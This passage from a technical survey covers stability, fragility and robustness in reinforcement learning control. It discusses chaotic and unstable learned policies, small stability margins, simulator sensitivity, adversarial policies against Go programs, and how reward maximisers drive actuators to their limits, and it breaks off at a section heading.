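Learning can also fail because the consequences of a bad action are hard to see. In *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces*, Pavse, Zurek and colleagues (2024) studied servers that choose which queue of jobs to work on. The goal is to minimize the total number of waiting jobs, averaged over an endless run without discounting. Pavse and colleagues call a policy stable if this average is finite, so if any stable policy exists, the best policy is stable by definition. Deep reinforcement learning agents trained for this goal still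 often let the queues grow very long.

The destabilising action in the two-queue example is to serve an empty queue while jobs wait in the other. Jobs arrive at random and service sometimes fails, so a queue can grow after a good choice or stay the same after a bad one. Once the queues have grown, the network also has to evaluate states far outside its training data, such as queues of 10,000 jobs when it was trained on queues of about 10.

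Pavse and colleagues measured how strongly an agent's first batch of experience discouraged the bad action, with larger positive numbers meaning stronger discouragement. The average over 20 trials was 0.09 with the plain cost and 0.25 when they added the change in queue length to the cost of each step. They prove that additions of this form do not change which policy is best, so the original objective was sound here, but the agent had difficulty learning from it.

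### Oscillation and drift in a robot task

Song and colleagues looked for instability in a task that a simple controller can solve. A simulated robot moves a peg to a chosen position on a surface and presses with a chosen force. The surface's shape and stiffness vary between episodes, with stiffness ranging from 1 to 31. The policy receives the position and force errors and their running totals 500 times a second. The reward penalises the errors and any abrupt change in the control signal.

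One policy has to work on every surface, so it can be unstable on some of them. Suppose the controller pushes back with k times the force error. With the experiment's time constant and step length, and ignoring the surface's bumps, the contact oscillates with growing amplitude once k times the stiffness exceeds about 9. This means k can be anything below about 9 on the softest surface but has to stay below 0.29 on the stiffest. The return averages over all surfaces, so a k that gives a faster response on most of them can raise the average while making the contact oscillate on the stiffest ones.

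Song and colleagues attribute drift to a different cause, the finite length of training episodes. Each episode lasted 8 seconds, and the peg could reach its goal in under 2. A flexible network can hold the peg at the goal until the episode ends even if the loop's true resting point is elsewhere, and the peg then creeps away. The discount factor, γ = 0.99, may also have contributed. At 500 steps a second, it made an error one second ahead count for less than 1% as much as a current error.

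They trained one agent with PPO and another with PPO plus constraints that force nearby trajectories to converge. The returns were about −100 and −70, respectively. At intervals during training, they ran 8,000 test trajectories of 16 seconds each and counted those that ended with an error above 0.4. For plain PPO, the share of these trajectories grew as training continued but stayed below 0.5%. Most of them were oscillating and a fair number were drifting. With a threshold of 0.2, the share rose from 0.06% after 5,000 episodes to 0.85% after 9,000. None of the constrained agent's trajectories ended with an error above 0.4.

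In this experiment, ordinary training produced a policy with a small unstable part, and the average return gave little sign of it. The experiment does not show that an unstable policy earns more reward than every stable one, because the constrained agent also earned the better return. Song and colleagues describe PPO's policies as local optima, meaning that no small change improves them. The constraints used a model of the robot, which most reinforcement learning agents do not have. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how often this happens in other applications.

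### Measuring chaos in trained policies

For a walking robot, there is no single resting state to converge to, so researchers often compare two nearly identical runs instead. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the average exponential rate at which they separate:

$$\lambda_1 = \lim_{t\to\infty}\ \lim_{D_0\to 0}\ \frac{\ln D_t - \ln D_0}{t}$$

Here $D_t$ is the distance between the states of the two runs after t steps. A negative exponent means that the runs converge. A system with several state variables has one exponent for each independent direction, and their sum gives the rate at which a small cloud of starting states expands or shrinks in volume. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use both quantities to classify a loop:

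| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Loop | What happens to two nearby runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| negative | negative | stable | they converge |
| positive | negative | chaotic | they separate but stay within a bounded region |
| positive | positive | unstable | they separate without settling into such a region |

A chaotic walker may stay upright and keep walking, but after a tiny disturbance, nobody can predict where its limbs will be a few seconds later.

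The exponent does not show whether a loop settles in the right place, since two runs can converge to the same wrong state. It also doesn't detect steady drift. Two copies of the drifting CartPole policy that start a millimetre apart stay a millimetre apart, which gives an exponent of zero. For the same reason, the best (lowest) possible exponent for a robot walking on flat ground is zero, unless its policy tracks its position along the ground. Without that tracking, a robot placed a millimetre further ahead stays a millimetre ahead.

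Young and Pugeault trained three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated tasks with three random seeds each. They estimated the exponents over 1,000 steps from 20 starting states, with initial disturbances of 0.0001. All three algorithms earned high rewards compared with an agent that did nothing. On the three simplest tasks (moving a point mass, balancing a pole and swinging one up), SAC and TD3 produced stable loops. Dreamer V3 produced mildly chaotic ones, in which the system circled within a region of high reward instead of coming to rest. On the four walking and running tasks, all three produced chaotic loops. The agent that did nothing had an exponent of zero throughout, so the sensitivity came from the policies.

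Young and Pugeault attribute the stable results to the rewards, which on the simple tasks are given for holding the system at a fixed location. But Dreamer V3 trained on the same rewards and still produced chaos, so the algorithm also affected whether the behaviour was stable.

To reduce the chaos, Young and Pugeault changed how Dreamer V3 learns. The algorithm already predicts future states with a learned, partly random model. They had it predict three possible futures from each state and added the variance between them to the quantity that training minimises. Training then favours actions whose consequences are easy to predict.

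| Task | Exponent, standard | Exponent, regularised | Reward, standard | Reward, regularised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
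| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

Only Pointmass became stable, and Cartpole Swingup became more chaotic. If the exponents are rates per step, a disturbance of 0.0001 in Walker Walk would grow to 1 after about 57 steps with the standard policy and 66 with the regularised one. Walker Stand improved more, from about 55 steps to 141. The standard Walker Stand policy had the largest exponent in the table, even though its reward was close to the maximum of 1,000.

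### A stronger remedy and its limits

Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, returned to the problem with a method that changes the reward after ordinary training. They ran each trained policy from 128 starting states and kept the run with the highest reward as a reference. They then replaced the task's reward with one that pays the policy for following this reference, and continued training. The new reward is

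$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{(\kappa d)^2 + 1}$$

where d is the distance between the robot's next observation and the point it should reach next on the reference run, and κ sets how quickly the payment falls with distance. Every observed variable counts towards d. By contrast, the original reward for Humanoid Walk constrains only the height, angle and speed of the torso, which leaves the policy free to move the limbs in many ways.

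With SAC, rewards changed little on most tasks and the exponents fell sharply. These figures are averages over three seeds:

| Task | Reward, SAC | Reward, SAC with GIFT | Exponent, SAC | Exponent, SAC with GIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker Walk | 975.7 | 974.4 | 0.0661 | 0.0047 |
| Walker Run | 758.8 | 735.1 | 0.0841 | 0.0106 |
| Humanoid Stand | 937.1 | 961.7 | 0.0654 | 0.0057 |
| Humanoid Walk | 919.6 | 939.7 | 0.1918 | 0.0034 |
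| Humanoid Run | 282.1 | 345.5 | 0.2058 | 0.0040 |

All the exponents are still positive, but much closer to zero. On Walker Walk, two sets of policies with almost the same reward differ fourteenfold in how fast small disturbances grow. That is strong evidence that the original reward did not determine stability. The rise in reward on the humanoid tasks fits Young and Pugeault's observation that chaotic motion sometimes made the standard robot fall over, so instability does lower the return when it causes a fall. The paper extends their 2024 result to PPO and humanoid robots, but it is not independent confirmation because the same two researchers produced both.

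Young and Pugeault also claim roughly a tenfold improvement for PPO, which their figures don't support. PPO's exponents fell by factors of about 1.3 to 3.2 on five tasks, and on Walker Walk the exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526 while the reward fell from 960.5 to 903.8. PPO never learned the humanoid tasks. On Humanoid Stand it earned 83.5 out of 1,000 with an exponent of 0.0116, already far lower than standard SAC's. After the extra training, the exponent fell to 0.0036 and the reward to 13.3, similar to what a robot lying still on the floor would produce.

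## Fragile: strategies that depend on training conditions

A policy can bring its machine to rest every time in training and still fail when the machine responds a little later or a little more strongly. Such a policy is stable under the training conditions but fragile.

The one-dimensional machine from the stability examples, whose deviation follows $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t$, shows the difference. If the penalty at each step is $x^2$, with none for control effort, the best controller is $u = -1.1x$, which removes the whole deviation in one step. Starting from $x = 1$, its total penalty is 1. The gentler controller $u = -0.218x$, which was best at $γ = 0.99$ when control effort was heavily penalized, has a discounted total of 4.35 under this penalty, from the same start.

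If every sensor reading arrives one step late, the fast controller's loop becomes $x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t - 1.1x_{t-1}$, which oscillates with an amplitude that grows by about 5% a step. Under the same delay, the gentle controller's deviation still shrinks in the long run, by about 16% a step. Without the delay, though, the fast controller stays stable even if the motor delivers anywhere from 10% to 190% of the intended push.

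A claim of robustness therefore has to specify which changes it covers. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) gives the control engineer's definition, in which a controller has robust stability if it stabilises every member of a stated set of possible processes. Two common measures are how much the strength of the machine's response can change (the gain margin) and how much delay can be added (the delay margin) before the loop becomes unstable. The paper also describes an experiment that estimates the delay margin without a model of the machine.

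### Optimal controllers with almost no margin

Both controllers in the example read the machine's exact state. Real controllers usually have noisy sensors that measure only part of it. The textbook version of this problem is linear quadratic Gaussian control (LQG), which adds random noise to the linear quadratic regulator. The optimal LQG controller estimates the full state from its measurements and applies a fixed gain to the estimate.

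In 1978 the control theorist John Doyle showed that an optimal linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller can have arbitrarily small stability margins, although controllers that read the full state have provably good margins in the linear quadratic problem. In his example, an unstable machine has two state variables and the controller measures only one. An estimator predicts how the machine will respond to each command, using an assumed motor strength. If the real motor is slightly stronger, the estimate is wrong, and the controller feeds that error back into the machine.

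In *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) tested whether a learned controller has the same weakness. They used gradient ascent to tune a policy's four adjustable numbers from 30,000 random starting points, without building Doyle's solution into the policy. The best policy they found came within about 8% of the optimum.

| Controller | Cost | Motor strengths with a stable loop | Phase margin |
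| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal LQG | 137,300 | 98.0% to 100.07% | 0.07° |
| Learned | 148,800 | 96.3% to 101.1% | 0.33° |

The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can tolerate before becoming unstable, expressed as a phase angle. For both controllers it is less than a thousandth of a full cycle. A motor 2% stronger than the one used in training would make either loop unstable, and motors in two robots of the same model can easily differ by that much.

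Venkataraman and Seiler computed the expected cost and its gradient exactly, rather than estimating them from simulated runs as an ordinary algorithm would, so sampling noise can't explain the small margins. Better training on the same cost would have moved the policy closer to Doyle's optimum, which is even more fragile.

The second example is a simplified flexible aircraft. In 25 training runs, the best policies scored between 4% and 18% worse than the optimum. Their disk margins, which measure tolerance to combined changes in the response's strength and lag, ranged from 1.013 to 1.31. The lowest margin allows the response to be about 1% stronger, and the highest allows 31%. Policies with similar scores can therefore differ greatly in how much change they tolerate.

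### A different simulator

A simulator approximates continuous motion in small time steps, using a rule called an integrator. The explicit Euler rule updates positions and velocities together from the old state. The semi-implicit rule updates velocities first, then uses the new velocities to update positions. Neither rule is exact, and a policy that works with only one of them depends on an incidental detail of the software.

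Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, changed the simulator's integrator and step size after training. The first task was to swing up a pendulum and balance it, with a maximum return of 0. They compared a deep network, a network of ten neurons, and short formulas, including one from earlier work by Landajuela and colleagues. Engineers often prefer such formulas because people can read them. Every controller was trained with the semi-implicit integrator and steps of 0.05 seconds. The table shows what happened when only the integrator changed.

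| Controller | Return, training integrator | Return, explicit Euler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep network | −149 | −138 |
| Ten-neuron network | −157 | −304 |
| Landajuela and colleagues' formula | −150 | −703 |
| Short formula tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 |
| Short formula tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 |

Landajuela and colleagues' formula scored within one point of the deep network under the training integrator. Its average loss was five times as large under the other integrator, and from some starting positions the pendulum kept oscillating and never balanced.

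Cyranka and colleagues proved that these endless oscillations exist. They used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range certain to contain the true value, so rounding errors can't produce a false orbit. They found such orbits for the published formula with both integrators at time steps of 0.01 seconds and smaller. Smaller steps follow the continuous physics more closely, so the formula's success seems to have depended on the larger steps used in training.

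They also searched for the worst starting states, leaving the training simulator unchanged. One of the short formulas scored −9,869.6 over 1,000 steps, the score of a pendulum hanging motionless straight down, which loses π² per step. The worst run they found for the deep network scored −426.

The second task was to swing up a pole on a cart, with a reward based on the pole's angle. The search also used a penalty on speed, and it found a formula that holds the pole almost upright while the cart accelerates away. This resembles the constructed drifting policy in CartPole, except that the cart speeds up. Changing the integrator barely affected the deep network's average return, which went from 382.9 to 381.2, but when the step size was halved, the search found runs with growing speeds for this network too.

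Deep networks were the most robust controllers that Cyranka and colleagues tested, although the paper's title suggests a problem with neural networks. The researchers conjecture that robustness increases with the number of parameters. Results from two small tasks are weak support for a general rule, but they do undermine the idea that a simple, readable controller must be safer.

### Pushing a walking robot

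In *Configuration Path Control*, Pankov (2022) trained ten controllers for a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a vertical plane. All ten started from an example of a humanlike gait and ended with similar gaits, returns and energy use per distance. In one test of the trained controllers, he added random noise to the joint torques, in another he multiplied each torque by a random factor fixed before the walk, and in a third he struck random parts of the body at random moments. Each disturbance grew until the walker fell, and Pankov averaged the time to the fall over 100 trials.

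The ten controllers differed considerably in how long they stayed up. Pankov calls the mean return "a poor indicator" of this kind of stability, because it doesn't measure how a policy performs outside its training conditions. A fall lowers the return only if something in training causes it.

He also built a second controller from each policy, using 10,000 states recorded in the last round of training. At every moment, this controller picks a recorded state that the walker can reach and that has a high expected return, then adds torque to steer the body towards it. It follows the sequence of postures without enforcing their timing. The new controllers withstood about four times as much torque noise and torque variation as the originals, and blows about twice as strong.

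This improvement needed no further training, and the target postures all came from the original policies' own walks, so the gait itself could survive much larger disturbances. The networks had learned which torques to apply along the usual path, but they responded badly once a push moved the body off it. This evidence comes from one simple simulated walker, and a three-dimensional robot with real feet could behave differently.

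### Small changes to the network's weights

Developers also change policies after training, for example by training them further or storing their weights at lower precision. The return landscape maps a network's weights to the return it earns. Jabs and colleagues measured one feature of this landscape, the variation after single updates. They built on *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* by Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), which found that one update to a policy can lead to a wide range of returns. Rahn and colleagues also found simple paths through weight space from failure-prone policies to steadier ones.

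Chaotic motion can make this landscape extremely rough. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, compare the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, the rate at which nearly identical runs separate, with the rate at which discounting shrinks later costs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A weight change of size δ starts a difference between two runs that grows like $\delta e^{\lambda t}$.
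2. Discounting multiplies the effect at step t by $\gamma^t$. If λ is below −ln γ, discounting wins, and the return changes at most in proportion to δ.
3. If λ is above −ln γ, the discounted difference grows until the runs are as far apart as the bounded state space allows. This takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps.
4. From then on, the costs of the two runs can differ by a fixed amount per step. The discount at that point is $\gamma^{\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda}$, which equals $\delta^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha = -\ln\gamma/\lambda$.

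The change in return is therefore at most a constant times $\delta^\alpha$. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1, and making the weight change a million times smaller reduces this bound only by a factor of four. When α is below 1, the landscape can be fractal, meaning jagged at every scale, and the gradient that training relies on may not exist.

At γ = 0.99, the threshold −ln γ is about 0.01. Young and Pugeault's standard SAC walkers and humanoids had exponents between 0.065 and 0.21. If those are rates per step, all were well above the threshold, and the extra training that rewarded a reference run brought the exponents below it in four of the five tasks.

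The theorem only gives an upper bound on how much the return can change. If the cost is constant, the landscape is flat however chaotic the motion. Wang and colleagues also note that the return is smooth if episodes have a finite length and the dynamics are differentiable, although it can still be very steep. In their experiments, the landscape looked smooth for a pendulum but jagged for an acrobot (a two-link pendulum driven at the elbow) and a hopping robot. They used randomly chosen weights, so the results show what training may encounter but do not measure how fragile a finished policy is.

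In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained policies still work after their weights are changed. They shifted each layer's weights in a random direction, by a chosen fraction of the layer's overall size, and checked whether the policy still solved its task. The width of a policy's neighbourhood is the fraction at which half of the shifted policies fail.

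One study compared PPO and several of its variants with evolution strategies, which test many randomly altered copies of a network and move its weights towards the copies that score well. This maximises the average return of the altered copies, so a policy scores badly if small changes to its weights sharply reduce its return. In every setting tested, across classic control and grid navigation tasks, evolution strategies produced policies whose weights could change further than PPO's before return fell. PPO's policies were just as sensitive along the gradient updates it actually made as in random directions, so the use of random directions probably does not explain the result.

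Policies that tolerated changes to their weights also tolerated some changes to the task. Nisioti and colleagues shifted the observations, altered the physics or reversed the actions, and recorded the return before any retraining. Evolution strategies had the highest return in 10 of 14 settings. On the simulated runner HalfCheetah, however, PPO and its variants earned higher returns, even when the task never changed. Nisioti and colleagues suggest that good policies for this task are finely tuned, and that gradient steps can climb narrow peaks in the return that evolution strategies smooth over.

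### Opponents that search for failures

An opponent, unlike friction or delay, can be trained to find the conditions under which a policy fails. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this with simulated humanoids that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which agents practise against copies of themselves. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. A normal blocker won 47% of the time, while a new blocker trained against the runner's frozen policy won 86% of the time without ever standing up.

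The new blocker needed less than 3% as much training as the runner. It won by lying in odd positions that made the runner's network produce bad movements, and the runner did better when it could not observe the blocker's position. The runner had learned to respond to opponents like those in its training, and an opponent that behaved differently could make it fall without touching it.

This weakness can persist in much stronger systems. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, and KataGo did not recognise that the ring was in danger until the attacker could capture it. The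 same method worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to win with it without a computer's help.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). KataGo's developers had already applied the first, which was to train it on hand-made examples of the attack. For the other two, Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained KataGo against new attackers and built a Go program with a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still won most of their games against every defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring.

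The attackers had a large advantage because they could practise for a long time against a program that did not change. KataGo was also strong against ordinary opponents, but its record against them did not reveal the weakness, and addressing the known failures did not remove the others.

### What robustness costs

Trainers can vary the conditions to try to make a policy less dependent on any one of them. During training, Venkataraman and Seiler multiplied the policy's commands by a random factor, drawn from ranges that extended up to 40% either side of 1. In both of their examples, a wider range gave larger stability margins but a lower return under the original conditions. A designer can therefore choose the range according to how much return they will give up for a larger margin.

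Designing a controller for more random noise does not necessarily help it tolerate changes in the machine itself. In Doyle's example, increasing the noise shrinks the optimal controller's stability margins. Noise pushes the machine from outside the control loop, whereas a stronger motor changes how the machine responds to every command. Penalising deviations more heavily also shrinks the margins in this example, so a reward that looks stricter can produce a more fragile controller.

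Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, found that training with noise had little benefit in a simulated cart-pole. Policies trained without noise usually performed best, even in noisy tests. Training with noise in the forces on the pole helped slightly at high noise levels, but this improvement disappeared when training continued for twice as many steps. These results fit Doyle's example, but Glossop did not vary physical properties such as mass or friction, so they don't show whether randomising those properties would help.

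She also compared PPO with two algorithms that train against an adversary that pushes the system, and with SAC, whose entropy bonus rewards random actions. All four performed similarly without disturbances. When a constant extra force acted on the cart, PPO's score held up until the force exceeded 5 newtons, while the others' scores fell at much smaller forces. PPO was the most robust in her tests, although it was the only one with neither an adversary nor an emphasis on randomness.

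In part of this comparison, Glossop averaged the reward over only the steps each run lasted. SAC sometimes scored higher than the other algorithms because it failed quickly and so had fewer steps in its average. In recordings of the runs, SAC had dropped the pole while PPO was still balancing it.

Entropy bonuses may work better on other tasks, because their effects vary. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) found that the shape of the return landscape depends heavily on the environment. On HalfCheetah, policies trained with different amounts of randomness reached similar final rewards. That result is about how well training works, so the robustness of the finished policy needs a separate test.

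More recent methods try to adapt when conditions change, but they are often tested on a narrow set of changes. *BAPR* (2026) studies simulated robots whose control signals suddenly switch sign or swap places. The method is given the possible switches in advance, and the paper calls this a stronger assumption than leaving mass, friction, terrain or delay unknown. BAPR's clearest gain over a method with the same information was on a reaching task, while a comparison on HalfCheetah with five random seeds was inconclusive.

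## Near the limit: why reward maximisers use up physical margins

Making a policy more tolerant of change usually lowers its return. For example, if the reward increases with speed, a policy that runs a motor at 75% of its torque limit earns less than one that runs it at 100%. The spare torque helps only when something goes wrong, which may happen too rarely in training to affect the average return. The best policy for such a reward therefore often runs the motor at its limit.

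### A one-metre move

Suppose a carriage has to move 1 m along a rail, from rest to rest, as fast as possible, and its motor can accelerate or brake it at up to 4 m/s². The fastest plan accelerates at full effort for half the distance and brakes at full effort for the other half. Covering a distance d this way with acceleration a takes

$$T = 2\sqrt{d/a}$$

which comes to 1.00 s, with a top speed of 2 m/s. A plan that keeps a quarter of the acceleration in reserve, and so never exceeds 3 m/s², takes 1.15 s. If each step of 0.02 seconds earns −1, the returns are −50 and −58.

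Holding the first 1% of acceleration in reserve adds about 0.5% to the journey time, and holding back the next 1% adds about the same, so the return keeps rising all the way to the limit. If the best setting were inside the range instead, a small step away from it would lower the return by almost nothing, and noisy training might stop anywhere nearby.

Suppose that worn brakes deliver only 3.6 m/s². The full-effort carriage starts braking at 2 m/s, needs 0.556 m to stop, and overshoots the target by 5.6 cm. No controller can prevent this once the carriage has passed the halfway point at that speed. If there is a wall 5 cm beyond the target, the carriage hits it. The gentler plan has a top speed of 1.73 m/s and needs only 3 m/s² of braking to stop at the target, so a controller that reads position and speed can press the worn brakes harder than planned and still stop there.

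### When theory predicts all-or-nothing control

Engineers call it bang-bang control when a controller switches between the extremes of its range and uses nothing in between, as the fast carriage does. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, explain when this is optimal. They consider a machine whose state s changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where the action a lies between −1 and 1. The machine earns reward at the rate r(s) − c(a), where c is the cost of effort. By Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in optimal control, the best action at each moment has to maximise

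$$w\,a - c(a)$$

where w is the future reward that one more unit of push would add. The answer depends on the cost of effort:

- If effort is free, the expression is a straight line in a, so its maximum lies at an end of the range. The best action is 1 when w is positive and −1 when w is negative, which is bang-bang control.
- If c(a) = |a|, the best action is a full push when w is above 1 or below −1, and no push when w is between them.
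- If c(a) = a², the best action is w/2, which usually lies inside the range. It reaches the limit when w reaches 2 or −2.

A squared penalty keeps the action below its limit only if the reward for pushing harder is small enough. If the total reward is wa − ka² and the limit is a = 1, the best action reaches the limit when w = 2k. A designer who wants a reserve therefore has to set k above half the largest value w can take.

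When the reward does not penalise effort and w stays at zero for a while, as can happen once a pole is balanced, the principle does not determine the action. Not pushing is then the natural choice, but a controller limited to the extremes has to keep alternating between full left and full right. The derivation also assumes continuous time and no randomness, although Seyde and colleagues say similar results hold with random disturbances.

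### Policies restricted to the extremes

To study this in learned policies, Seyde and colleagues used eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a common benchmark. Six have no effort penalty (Cartpole Sparse, Cheetah Run, Dog Walk, Finger Spin, Quadruped Run and Walker Walk), and two have one (Cartpole Swingup and Humanoid Walk). Policies for such tasks usually draw each action from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The researchers replaced it with a random choice between the lowest and highest possible action for each actuator, with the network setting the probabilities. They did this in four algorithms (PPO, SAC, MPO and DreamerV2), with four seeds each.

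The scores appear as learning curves rather than in a table. On most tasks, the coin-toss policies scored about the same as the originals. They did worse on the Cartpole tasks with SAC and on Finger Spin with DreamerV2. On Cartpole Swingup, they balanced the pole but kept incurring the effort penalty because they could not apply small forces.

The ordinary policies also favoured the extremes, most clearly on the Finger, Walker and Quadruped tasks. On Cartpole Swingup, they used full force to swing the pole up and almost none to hold it there, as the theory suggests for a reward that penalises effort.

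Using extreme actions did not make these policies noticeably more fragile than ordinary ones. Seyde and colleagues tested both kinds with delayed, noisy, frozen and missing sensor readings, and with less frequent control, and both lost similar amounts of reward. They attribute this to the robot's body smoothing out abrupt commands. Since the ordinary policies often used extreme actions too, a comparison with gentler policies is a fairer test. Penalties for effort and for abrupt changes made the actions gentler on the Walker and Quadruped tasks, but the gaits became only slightly more robust, and the Quadruped's score on the original reward fell.

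That is good evidence that maximum effort isn't fragile in every respect. But none of these tests weakened the motors after training, the change that makes the carriage fail, and simulated motors don't overheat or wear out.

Effort penalties can also stop an agent from learning. When Seyde and colleagues added one to tasks where rewards were hard to find, the ordinary agents saved effort instead of exploring and ended with a return of zero. The coin-toss agents could only move at full strength, so they found the reward and solved the tasks.

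### How the algorithm can push actions to the bound

If a policy restricted to extreme actions scores as well as an unrestricted one, extreme actions are sufficient for that score but may not be necessary. In *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated pair of legs with 80 muscles, trained with PPO to follow a recording of a person walking. The reward has no effort penalty, but it also gives nothing extra for going faster than the recording. They counted an action as near a bound if it lay within 5% of either end of the range, so a policy choosing uniformly at random would be near a bound 10% of the time.

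| Policy | Return | Actions near a bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clipped Gaussian, standard muscles | 12,389 | 89% |
| Clipped Gaussian, muscles respond instantly | 13,437 | 87% |
| Clipped Gaussian, muscles tense and relax equally fast | 12,072 | 89% |
| Beta distribution | 13,698 | 15% |

The extreme actions changed with the policy's probability distribution but hardly at all with the muscles, so muscle physics does not explain them. A Gaussian has no limits, so the software clips any sample outside the muscle's range to the nearest bound. A Beta distribution needs no clipping because it lies entirely inside the range. With the same reward, the Beta policy mostly avoided the bounds and still earned a competitive return.

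He, Zhou and colleagues trace much of the problem to the entropy bonus, which PPO software commonly calculates before clipping. The entropy of a Gaussian with mean μ and spread σ is log σ plus a constant, so the bonus keeps widening the distribution but doesn't bring back a mean that has drifted out of range. In the trained policy with standard muscles, 82% of the means lay outside the range. Either the out-of-range means or the wide spread was enough to cause the problem, since 84% of actions were still near a bound with all the spread removed, and 78% were with every mean centred and the spread kept.

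They then replaced clipping with a smooth squashing function, tanh, and compared three ways of handling entropy. If entropy is measured after squashing, the gradient of the entropy bonus with respect to the mean is $-2\,\mathbb{E}[\tanh u]$, where u is the sample before squashing. This pulls the mean towards the middle of the range. They repeated the comparison using separate PPO software on a task where a simulated dog has to stand.

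| Entropy bonus | Walking: return | Walking: near a bound | Dog: return | Dog: near a bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured before squashing | 13,829 | 71% | 470 | 46% |
| None | 16,011 | 30% | 464 | 24% |
| Measured after squashing | 15,539 | 19% | 594 | 5% |

A change to one training term cut the share of near-limit actions in the walking task from 71% to 19%, and the return went up. On the dog, measuring entropy after squashing also cut direct jumps between opposite extremes from 4.7 to 0.06 per second. The reward was the same throughout, so it cannot be the only cause of extreme actions. These results come from one algorithm, tested only in simulation with three seeds per policy. The carriage example still holds, because its reward increases with every bit of extra speed.

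*Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that the learning method matters. It reports how often two methods used more than 95% of the available action. In a maze with a simulated humanoid, one method did so 0.7% of the time and the other 92.3%. In the hardest maze with a four-legged robot, the first method did so more often than the second, at 61% compared with 36%.

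*Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) describes how a policy can get stuck at a bound. Fast learning and aggressive exploration can push a network's output into the flat part of the tanh curve. The gradient almost vanishes there, so training corrects the policy only slowly. Meanwhile, the controller responds to small errors with large commands, which makes the aircraft oscillate.

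Even when bang-bang control is optimal, spending more time at the bound does not necessarily help. *Unthrottling the Tanh Jacobian in SAC* (2026) found that ordinary SAC's 95th-percentile action was already about 97% of the maximum on a task of this kind. An extra push towards the bound increased saturation and lowered the return in a simple test problem, because the hard part is timing the switch. If the carriage starts braking 0.05 s late, it overshoots by 21 cm, even with full effort throughout.

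### Power and oscillation on a real drone

In *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) found that trained agents took near-binary actions even when the ideal action was equal to the error they had to correct. The agents responded to small errors with close to a full push, and oscillated around the goal.

On a real quadrotor, such oscillation can overheat the motors or make the drone unflyable. The researchers started from Neuroflight, earlier flight-control software that uses a network trained with PPO. It tracked the pilot's commands reasonably well in simulation, but its motor commands could change rapidly enough to cause these problems, even though its developers had designed the reward to encourage smooth control.

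Mysore and colleagues left smoothness out of the reward and put it in the training objective:

$$J - \lambda_T\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(s_{t+1}) \rVert - \lambda_S\,\lVert \pi(s_t) - \pi(\bar{s}_t) \rVert$$

Here $J$ is the usual objective and $\bar{s}_t$ is a state close to $s_t$. The weight $\lambda_T$ sets how strongly training discourages different actions at successive steps, and $\lambda_S$ sets how strongly it discourages different actions in similar states. In simulation, with a reward only for tracking, the smoothed policies tracked about as well as ordinary PPO while using less than 20% of peak motor output.

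The table shows results from real flights. PID is a classical controller that responds to the current error, its running total and its rate of change. The oscillation score is higher when the motor signal contains more rapid variation.

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees/s) | Current (amps) | Oscillation score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
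| PPO with smoothing | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

Smoothing cut the current by 79% and the oscillation score by 96% compared with Neuroflight, but it raised the tracking error by 79%. Mysore and colleagues considered that error acceptable for flight. PID tracked slightly better than Neuroflight with about a third of the current, so Neuroflight gained little from its extra power. The smoothed policy's figures average ten trained agents, whereas Neuroflight's come from its developers' best agent.

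Too much smoothing can harm control. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested Mysore and colleagues' method on following square and cosine waves, and found that the agent could not follow them well when differences between actions were strongly penalised. Filtering the commands of a trained policy is even riskier. When Mysore and colleagues tried this on their simple problem, some filters caused overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control, because the network had learned to control a machine without a filter.

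### A humanoid that gets up too violently

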